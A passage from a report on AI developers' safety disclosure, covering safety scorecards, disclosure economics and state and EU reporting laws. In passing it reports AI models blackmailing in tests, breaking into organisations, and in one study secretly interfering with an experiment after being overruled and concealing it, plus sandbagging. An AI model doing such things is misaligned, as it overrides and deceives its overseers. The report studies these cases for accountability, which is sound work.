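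The August post correcting the record led to more bad headlines, including TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) two days later. In July, Anthropic had stressed that its models had not deliberately tried to escape a test environment, but ABC News still titled its article *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). A company whose models had broken into three organisations would have faced bad headlines whatever it wrote, though a communications department could conclude from this coverage that careful explanations do little good.

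### Regulators

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about their incidents. The Bloomberg report did not mention plans to investigate Meta or Google, so other companies could take this as a reason to say less. But the Commission may also have chosen OpenAI and Anthropic because their incidents were severe. OpenAI's models had compromised a major platform, and Anthropic had disclosed four incidents besides the one in Britain. Hugging Face and the AI Security Institute would have brought at least part of this to regulators' attention even if the two developers had published nothing.

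How the Commission uses the disclosures will matter more than whether it investigates. Companies will have an incentive to publish if it treats a prompt and full report as a reason for leniency. But if it uses the details mainly to build a case against whoever supplied them, lawyers will advise the next company to issue a statement as short as Meta's.

### Whether companies then published less

Goldman's examples of companies being less open predate the blackmail story, so the reaction to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 cannot have caused them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish its report on the model until weeks later, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no model report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

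In the same month as the blackmail story, OpenAI launched a web page for its safety test results. By late 2026 its model reports showed how scores changed with effort and which tests counted towards its thresholds. This is the opposite of what Goldman feared, although new laws and outside criticism could have led to the improvement even if OpenAI did fear headlines. There is less evidence about Google and Meta. Both confirmed their hacking incidents, but that is little evidence of whether they run or publish tests like the blackmail scenario.

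Anthropic published more after the backlash against it. Besides the 16-model study, it released its pilot sabotage report in October 2025 and its Risk Reports in 2026. After the hacking incidents, it gave METR access to records beyond the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. It also promised regular reports on model behaviour, with criteria for what to include.

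Outside criticism also continued. In October 2026, METR published a short review of part of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, a company's right to veto a review can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

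Anthropic also kept running the kind of test that had produced the bad news. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models from six developers in new fictional scenarios. They reported four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling records to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. They also published the transcripts.

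In one scenario, a manager overruled a model's objection to an experiment at an AI company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. None of the other ten models interfered secretly, but many did so openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

In this study, Lynch and colleagues relied more on individual cases than the 2025 study had, and they told readers not to rank the models. The caution is justified, because a model that secretly interferes in 10% of runs still has a 12% chance of showing no interference in twenty runs. They had also developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the other models may have looked better partly because nobody had searched as hard for their weaknesses. The study included unflattering results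 for Claude, which an organisation that had decided to avoid such publicity would be unlikely to have published, although a cynic could point out that the most alarming example on Anthropic's own site now involved a competitor.

Lynch and colleagues say Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against blackmail in the original scenarios. This supports the second half of Manheim's comparison, that a company which publishes a bad number has a reason to reduce it. But part of the improvement could come from training on situations like the published test, and the new failures appeared in scenarios the old test did not cover.

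### Rewards and costs of candour

Mostly specialists rewarded Anthropic for the blackmail disclosure. Mowshowitz called its model report a "treasure trove". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Goldman, said such information was for people like him, and that they were a small minority. The harm came from a much larger audience that saw the headlines and did not read the 120-page report. The same disclosure could therefore help a company that cares mainly about recruiting researchers and hurt one that sells to the general public.

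Cooperation after an incident can also earn goodwill. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, so it is better evidence of good relations between the companies than of increased trust from outsiders. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, but in the same passage explained why its own incidents were different.

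Effects on customers are harder to judge. A business that plans to give an AI agent access to its email has good reason to prefer a supplier that tests for blackmail and sabotage, but it may also avoid a model after reading about that model's bad results. Nobody appears to have measured which reaction is more common. Published grades of AI companies give some credit for disclosure, but a higher grade does little for a company if buyers don't look at it.

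Candour may also give a company more influence over rules. Michael Gerstenhaber of Anthropic told Goldman before the Opus 4 release that the company wanted to press every lab to improve safety. In September 2026 Anthropic cited its own models' failures as a reason for a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Such an argument is more believable when a company admits failures against its own interest. The admission also suits a company that wants industry-wide rules because it would rather not slow down alone, as Anthropic had said in February.

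The claim that companies are punished for candour is therefore partly right. Anthropic was criticised for behaviour that competitors' models shared, mainly because it had looked for that behaviour. These two episodes give little support to the further claim that punishment makes companies publish less, but they are a weak test. If each of four companies were equally likely to publish more or less after a scandal, all four would publish less one time in 16 by chance. The companies' decisions are also not independent, because they copy one another, and new laws and more capable models arrived during the same period.

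Readers also cannot tell from published documents which tests a company decided not to run. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that earlier Claude models had the same tendency to blackmail, but that nobody had looked for it until the company audited Opus 4. A developer frightened by the headlines of May 2025 could have cancelled a similar audit without leaving a public trace. To detect that, an outside reviewer would need confidential lists of the behaviour tests each developer proposed, ran and published before and after a scandal.

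## The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

News coverage of AI testing tends to focus on one alarming result, but the designers of a scorecard can choose what earns credit. Two scorecards have been used to grade AI developers over several editions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and other American universities score companies on how much they disclose.

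### How the Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute released the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July, and it was still the latest in early December. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, mostly from public documents such as model reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave the companies letter grades, each grading only the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

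Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute did not set weights for the indicators, so a company cannot work out how much a new test would add to its grade. This makes the grade harder to game, but also harder to learn from. Small differences in overall scores mean little. If one of seven reviewers changed one company's grade in one area by a whole letter, that company's overall score would move by 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.02, which is twice the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

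### Results, practice and openness

A scorecard can grade test results, testing practice or openness about practice. If a model scores 10% on a dangerous task with one attempt and 65% with ten, its developer gets a better grade for results by allowing one attempt, but a better grade for practice by allowing ten. On openness, the developer gets credit for stating the number of attempts, whatever it was.

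The Safety Index mixes all three. For current harms, the reviewers saw results from four outside benchmark collections, which mostly measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Developers cannot choose easy conditions for tests that outsiders run, but they can train their models on similar questions.

Even here, the published figures depend on which results are counted. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark combines five tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on one of them, a test of social bias, probably because of a technical problem, since even guessing should get some questions right. Its listed average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Google from joint fourth to seventh of the eight companies with results. Leaving out a faulty result is reasonable, but the institute doesn't explain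 the omission in its sheet. Meta's model had no results on any of the four collections, so the reviewers had to grade the company on other evidence.

The risk assessment area mainly measures what companies do, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities, run controlled trials with people, and let outsiders test a model before release. The information sharing area covers both openness and policy positions. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could lose credit for disagreeing with the statement even if it described its tests perfectly.

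Reporting an alarming result does not seem to have lowered any company's grade for risk assessment. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in both biology and hacking, while Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its critical thresholds in both. Both companies got a C+, and the institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. However, two companies are too few to establish that the reviewers ignored test results, and the grading scale gives reviewers a reason to consider them. An A requires comprehensive tests and "no serious harm potential", while a B requires that serious harms be well controlled. A developer whose excellent tests uncovered a serious danger could therefore apparently get no more than a B. This has not mattered so far, because no company has come close to an A, but the institute could easily remove the problem by grading harm separately.

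### Credit for describing elicitation

The institute acknowledges in its grading sheets that developers have an incentive to choose lenient tests. One of the risk assessment indicators avoids adding to that incentive because companies earn credit for explaining their elicitation clearly and none for scoring low on the test. A developer that tested weakly can either describe what it did, which lets readers see the weakness, or omit the description and lose credit.

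The sheet that the reviewers received lists the techniques each company reported:

| Company and model | Repeated attempts | Tools | Version with fewer safeguards | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Up to 12 | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Up to 30 | Yes | Yes | D+ |
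| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | D- |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | F |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | F |

The reported numbers of attempts come from particular hacking tests. Meta reported the most attempts but still finished a full letter grade below the leaders. The four companies that reported nothing about elicitation all failed the area, which gives companies a reason to report it, as the indicator should. But the grade combines six indicators, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much elicitation contributed.

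The sheet is less useful for comparing the leaders with one another. It records that a developer gave its model tools, but not how good the tools were or how much they raised the score. Most of Google's entry comes from its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's entry is ambiguous about how successes were counted, which can change a result completely. One part of the sheet indicates that Anthropic measured how often single attempts succeeded over ten trials of each hacking challenge, while another indicates that it counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under STREAM, the standard that Reed and colleagues applied to biology tests, developers would report more of this detail.

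### How the Transparency Index counts disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

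IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum were closer together: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. That is plausible, but companies with similar lawyers, competitors and trade secrets might reach similar scores even if they ignored the ranking.

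The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think these customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. If so, these customers' demands may explain more of IBM's openness than its public ranking does.

The total score barely reflects dangerous-capability testing, since only five of the 100 indicators concern risks. Google scored higher than OpenAI overall but earned one of those five points, while OpenAI earned three. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Some of the other nine may have tested for risks and kept the results private. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting its risks could expose the company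 to lawsuits.

### What changed over three editions

The clearest evidence that a scorecard changed companies' behaviour comes from the Transparency Index's 2024 edition. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 on the same 100 indicators. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. The researchers had begun asking companies to submit their own reports, and that request may have prompted the disclosures as much as the score did. Much of the new information concerned data workers, computing power and usage policies. Some of it was easy to provide. Several companies, for example, explained that they did not use human labour to create training data.

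In 2025 the average fell to 40.7, but both the test and the set of companies had changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones, making several of the requirements stricter. They also scored four companies that were not in the 2024 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged about 22 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points, compared with 17 overall. Individual companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

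Some companies did become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Other lost points reflect a change in the product being scored. Mistral lost a point partly because anyone could download the model that the researchers scored in 2024, but not the one they scored in 2025.

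Companies also learned how to answer. The 2025 edition gave an example of a good disclosure for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the example's format. This makes answers easier to compare, but part of a high score may reflect how well a company fills in the form, which takes less work than improving a test.

### Companies that do not answer

Five of nine companies answered the Safety Index survey in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Five of eight had answered for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the index began, so at least one of the five must not have answered for the previous edition.

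Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so not answering directly lowers a company's score, but probably only slightly. xAI got a D for information sharing, better than its overall F. Its failing grade for current harms hurt its overall grade more. For that grade, the reviewers cited reports that its model Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including minors.

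Answering can also attract criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their outside tests took place, and neither received that recommendation. OpenAI still scored highest in the risk assessment area, so its candour may have helped it more than it hurt.

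The Transparency Index has lost more participants. Its researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies also sell to businesses.

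The researchers used public information to compile reports on six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Those six averaged 25 points, while companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54. Much of this gap exists because only a company can supply information that was not already public. But the six were also somewhat less open on indicators where unpublished information could not affect the score, such as whether a company had released its code.

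The remaining ten companies got no score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. As with the surgeons' voluntary ratings, a company that expects a bad result can therefore sometimes keep it from being published by not taking part, unless the company is so prominent that the researchers score it anyway.

### What the companies object to

Mistral has made the most specific objection. After coming last in the Safety Index, it said that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have their own copy. However, companies get credit on another indicator for letting people run a model privately.

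Z.ai, like Mistral, lets people download its leading model, yet it scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, the highest of eight companies, while Mistral scored 0.40. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break common policies. Letting people download the model therefore does not explain Mistral's benchmark results. Mistral also had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey, though a company can publish a framework and answer a survey whatever kind of model it releases.

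Other companies have mostly avoided disputing their grades. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) quotes their responses to the previous edition. OpenAI said it shared its safety frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards, and Google DeepMind promised to keep improving its safety work as its models advanced. xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Five companies did not comment.

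Companies gave reasons for withholding particular facts from the Transparency Index. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Google argued that publishing details of its training data could help people poison it, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. These reasonable concerns are about how a company builds a model, not how it tests one.

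### Claims that the graders cannot check

The institute cannot independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Because companies also choose what to publish, the reviewers often cannot tell whether a company does something badly or merely describes it badly. The institute does not grade some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

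This weakens the elicitation indicator in particular. A developer could exaggerate its efforts, and the reviewers would have no test records to compare with its account. The Transparency Index has a similar weakness, since a specific but inaccurate answer could earn a point.

One of its indicators is harder to satisfy with words alone, because it requires a company to publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Only IBM did so. IBM's published results covered risks such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information, where releasing the questions does little harm. A developer could not safely publish detailed questions about biological weapons.

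The Transparency Index's grading is easier to check than the Safety Index's. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports on all 13 companies, so readers can see what each disclosed. The Safety Index relies more on judgment. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers and some of their comments, but it acknowledges that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their grades and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent.

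### Whether grades changed the tests

The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. Some evidence suggests that companies now describe their tests better. In the institute's 2025 table, five of eight developers had given no account of their elicitation. By the summer of 2026, three still had nothing listed. Meta had moved from no account to one of the most detailed, and xAI mentioned one technique.

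Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ between the two editions, while the grades of four of the other seven companies fell. The index may have influenced Meta, but the company had also changed its AI leadership, and disclosure laws were taking effect in the United States and Europe. Meta could also have been using the same techniques all along without reporting them.

Controlled trials with people provide better evidence of whether the tests themselves changed. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The December 2025 edition criticised Anthropic for discontinuing them, according to Euronews (2025). Anthropic then reported controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, including one in which biology experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a virus. These trials look like a response to the criticism, although two months is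 a short time to plan and run such a study. Anthropic did not repeat them for Opus 4.7, and in July the institute found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial on the model it graded.

The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its future scores with relatively modest effort. Most concern written policies, decision-making, whistleblower protection and public positions on regulation, so companies could follow much of the advice without improving their tests. The institute does advise xAI to test for more dangerous capabilities and Mistral to improve its weak benchmark results.

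No evidence has emerged that a company weakened its tests to get a better grade, either. The elicitation indicator does not reward weaker tests, and the grades probably matter little to companies compared with a release date or a capability threshold. But readers would struggle to notice weaker tests, because they cannot compare a company's testing effort from one edition to the next. The institute already collects much of the information needed for this comparison. If it published the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards for the same kind of test in every edition, readers could notice a drop in effort much more easily.

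## Public and confidential reporting under AI laws and independent review

The graders of the AI Safety Index depend on what companies choose to publish or tell them. Several governments have begun to require companies to disclose more. But economists have argued since the 1980s that requiring a company to publish everything it knows about its product can lead it to learn less about it.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

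In 1985 the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed a seller that can take a test to learn how good its product is. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), a paper on the market for tests, summarises their result. The seller takes the test and discloses the outcome if it is allowed to keep the outcome private, but does not take the test if it must publish any outcome it obtains.

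Matthews and Postlewaite assumed the test was free, but a small cost makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose half of all products are safe and worth 100 to buyers, and half are risky and worth 40. An untested product is therefore worth 70 on average. A test costs the seller 5.

If disclosure is voluntary, nobody tests and every product sells for 70, one seller can do better by testing. It can charge 100 if the result is good, or stay silent and still get 70 if the result is bad, so testing brings in 85 on average, or 80 after the cost of the test. As more sellers do this, buyers become more suspicious of unpublished results, because more of the silent sellers are hiding bad ones. The price of a product with no published result falls towards 40, so the remaining sellers have to test to avoid that price. Eventually all sellers test, and staying silent no longer helps those with bad results.

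When sellers must disclose their test results, a silent seller cannot be hiding a bad one, so buyers conclude that it has not tested and pay 70. Testing would bring in either 100 or 40, which also averages 70, but it costs 5, so no seller tests.

The argument holds only if buyers notice that a result is missing and draw the right conclusion, which they often don't. Dranove and Jin (2010), in the review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, point out that restaurants did not usually display their hygiene reports until regulators required it. The argument also depends on a law that works, because a duty to disclose gives a company no reason to stop testing if it can test in secret and deny it.

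Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a more realistic case in which testing costs some firms more than others and buyers cannot tell who has tested. A seller may then publish nothing because it has not tested. Suppose that testing costs half the sellers 5 and the other half 40. Under voluntary disclosure, only the first half test, and those who find that their product is risky, a quarter of all sellers, do not disclose it. Buyers pay 60 for a product with no published result, because two-thirds of these products are untested and worth 70 on average, and one-third have undisclosed bad results and are worth 40. Under a duty to disclose, nobody tests, so the public sees no bad results under either rule.

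In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces testing, but firms still do some because knowing a product's risk lets them set a more profitable price. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and more good results being published, but buyers never learn about the bad results.

### When less testing is a loss

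More testing is not always worthwhile. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to investigate, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. In the first version of the example, every seller spends 5 on a test that does not improve the products. If buyers would have bought them all anyway, the tests only affect which sellers get more money.

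Buyers can also use the information. Suppose a buyer who knows about the fault can easily repair it, which raises the value of a risky product from 40 to 60. A seller that has to disclose then gets 80 on average by testing, or 75 after the cost of the test, compared with 70 for an untested product. It tests because the information is worth more to the buyer than the test costs, and the seller can charge for it.

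AI developers can seldom charge for what they learn from a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a developer learns that its model could help someone make a pathogen, it can add filters, but most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Shavell's argument for mandatory disclosure is therefore weaker here. Voluntary disclosure also puts less pressure on sellers who don't disclose, because customers who want help with spreadsheets will not pay much less for a model that nobody has tested for biological weapons. Regulators, journalists and insurers might care more about the missing test, but they don't set the model's price.

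Developers also tend to know something about a model before they test it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, use the example of a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If the owner has to disclose a surveyor's report, the safest course is not to hire a surveyor and to sell to someone who assumes the average risk. Owners of better houses may meanwhile pay for surveys that only serve to set their houses apart. Similarly, a developer whose model has just done surprisingly well on ordinary biology questions would have the most to gain from skipping the harder tests.

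Even so, Bar-Gill and Porat find that mandatory disclosure works better in their basic model. Voluntary disclosure can be better when the model includes complications such as investigation costs that differ between sellers. They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the contract is signed. The seller then has more reason to investigate than under immediate disclosure, and the buyer can still make repairs. A rule that let developers publish test results months after release would be loosely similar, though many people might already have used the model by then.

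In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the choice of disclosure rule would not matter under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers would get compensation in any case, so a published risk would not deter them from buying. This assumes that the company can pay, and a pandemic could cost far more than any developer owns.

None of these works measured how AI developers respond to disclosure rules. Dranove and Jin raise the possibility that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish them all.

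### Requiring the test as well

Regulators could require the test along with the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should make them disclose everything, but they doubt that regulators know enough to exercise that control. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

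Such gaps would be wider in AI because AI models change faster than brakes do. A set of hacking tasks that was hard in spring may be too easy by autumn. And if a rule required only that developers test their models, a developer could comply by giving its model one attempt and no tools.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers that can choose their own test. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that announces only that its model is below a capability threshold is reporting a pass/fail result, and a higher regulatory standard for elicitation would make that result more informative.

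### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments under the framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify which tests companies must run or the minimum effort they must put into them.

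This is close to the arrangement that worried the economists, since a developer must publish its results but largely decides what to test. The duty to follow the framework provides some protection, because a company that has promised to test for biological weapons cannot stop without publishing the changed framework and justifying the change. But a company can write a vague framework in the first place.

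State officials receive some information that the public does not. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every quarter. Charnock and colleagues cite this schedule in support of their proposal for quarterly public reports. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office is to publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 2027.

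A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Describing the redactions is better for readers than leaving them unmarked, because readers at least know where to ask questions.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The ban gives readers more reason to believe a developer that says it gave its model ten attempts and a full set of tools. But it makes precise claims riskier than vague ones, because an investigator can check the number of attempts against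 the company's records but would struggle to disprove a claim of "extensive testing".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers above the same revenue level. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can act against false statements as well as missing reports. Within three days, a developer can report that an incident happened but often can't explain why. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of its 2026 hacking incidents, so officials should expect corrections.

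Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote its central duty to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". A developer must also publish a framework describing its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

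A compliance audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, but it is less suited to judging whether those promises were any good. If a framework calls for one attempt at each hacking task, an auditor could confirm that the company made one attempt at each and issue a clean report, however weak the test was.

The word "retain" also suggests that the developer will hire the auditor. Dranove and Jin note that bond issuers likewise choose and pay the agencies that rate their debt, which may tempt an agency to be generous to win more business. They also cite research showing that published ratings can be biased even when every agency is honest, because issuers can approach several agencies and publish the most favourable result. Chatbot Arena's best-of-27 problem could therefore recur if developers approached several auditors. Illinois could make this harder by requiring developers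 to name their auditor before the work begins and to disclose any change.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Companies can sign a more detailed Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

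A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model's tests and safeguards, but has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. So a developer might have to tell the AI Office how it elicited a model's abilities but publish only a few general sentences about them.

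The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web reported when these powers took effect in August 2026. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to its requests for information.

The European system therefore reduces the publicity an alarming result receives, but the Commission that receives the result can still keep the model off the market. Developers that worry about bad press should be more candid under this system than under California's, but the system gives those that worry about a delayed release no reason to be.

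A company can choose to publish what it could report confidentially. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are public apart from redactions, seem to contain broadly what developers must give officials in SB 53's quarterly reports and the reports required by the EU's Code. They also mention that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. A regulator therefore won't necessarily hold a company to its best-known safety policy.

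### How much outside evaluators can see

The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model but does not specify what this means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, and learn little about how it was built. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information about the model. At the highest, they can examine the model fully and train it.

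Only evaluators at the highest level could use the extra training that restored hidden abilities in the sandbagging contest. Evaluators at the lowest level might get the same low score as the developer and appear to confirm it. This would be misleading whether they published the score or gave it to a regulator in confidence.

Evaluators also need time, and *Expanding External Access* lists more than 20 working days as the long end of its range for assessments. More time lets evaluators fix faulty tests and rerun them, which can correct scores that are too high or too low.

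Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. An outsider who can train a model and study its filters learns how to get around them, and evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry technical knowledge from one to another. *Expanding External Access* argues that companies can manage most of these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. If so, the need for secrecy limits what evaluators can publish much more than what they can see.

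### What a reviewer may publish

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication for reviews by evaluators who work inside a company. In each case the company itself receives the full findings:

| What the reviewers publish | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A notice | Which company was reviewed, when and for what purpose | Readers may take the review itself as a sign of safety |
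| A summary | Main findings, limits on access and recommendations | Readers cannot examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | Methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

A detailed report is of little use if the company can rewrite it. Charnock and colleagues propose leaving editorial control with the reviewers, limiting the time the company has to request changes, and having the reviewers state whether any removal affects the conclusions.

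Practice so far has been mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR did not need their approval for the text. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each place. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review. The published report described its methods and evidence in detail and explained how significant the redactions were, so OpenAI does not seem to have used this power to remove the report's substance, but another company might.

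Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings but still allow the reviewers to announce that a review had taken place. They point out that this could persuade more companies to take part but would also let a company suppress bad findings. As with hospitals' voluntary ratings, silence looks suspicious only where most others publish. An exit clause would therefore do less damage where full reports are the norm, and less still if the announcement had to say that the company had blocked publication.

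A company can avoid even this by not inviting reviewers. When reviews happen only at the company's discretion, it may commission them mainly when it expects a good result. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping reviewers there continuously instead, which other industries already accept. At least two government inspectors are stationed at each American nuclear power plant, and the largest American banks have examiners on site all the time.

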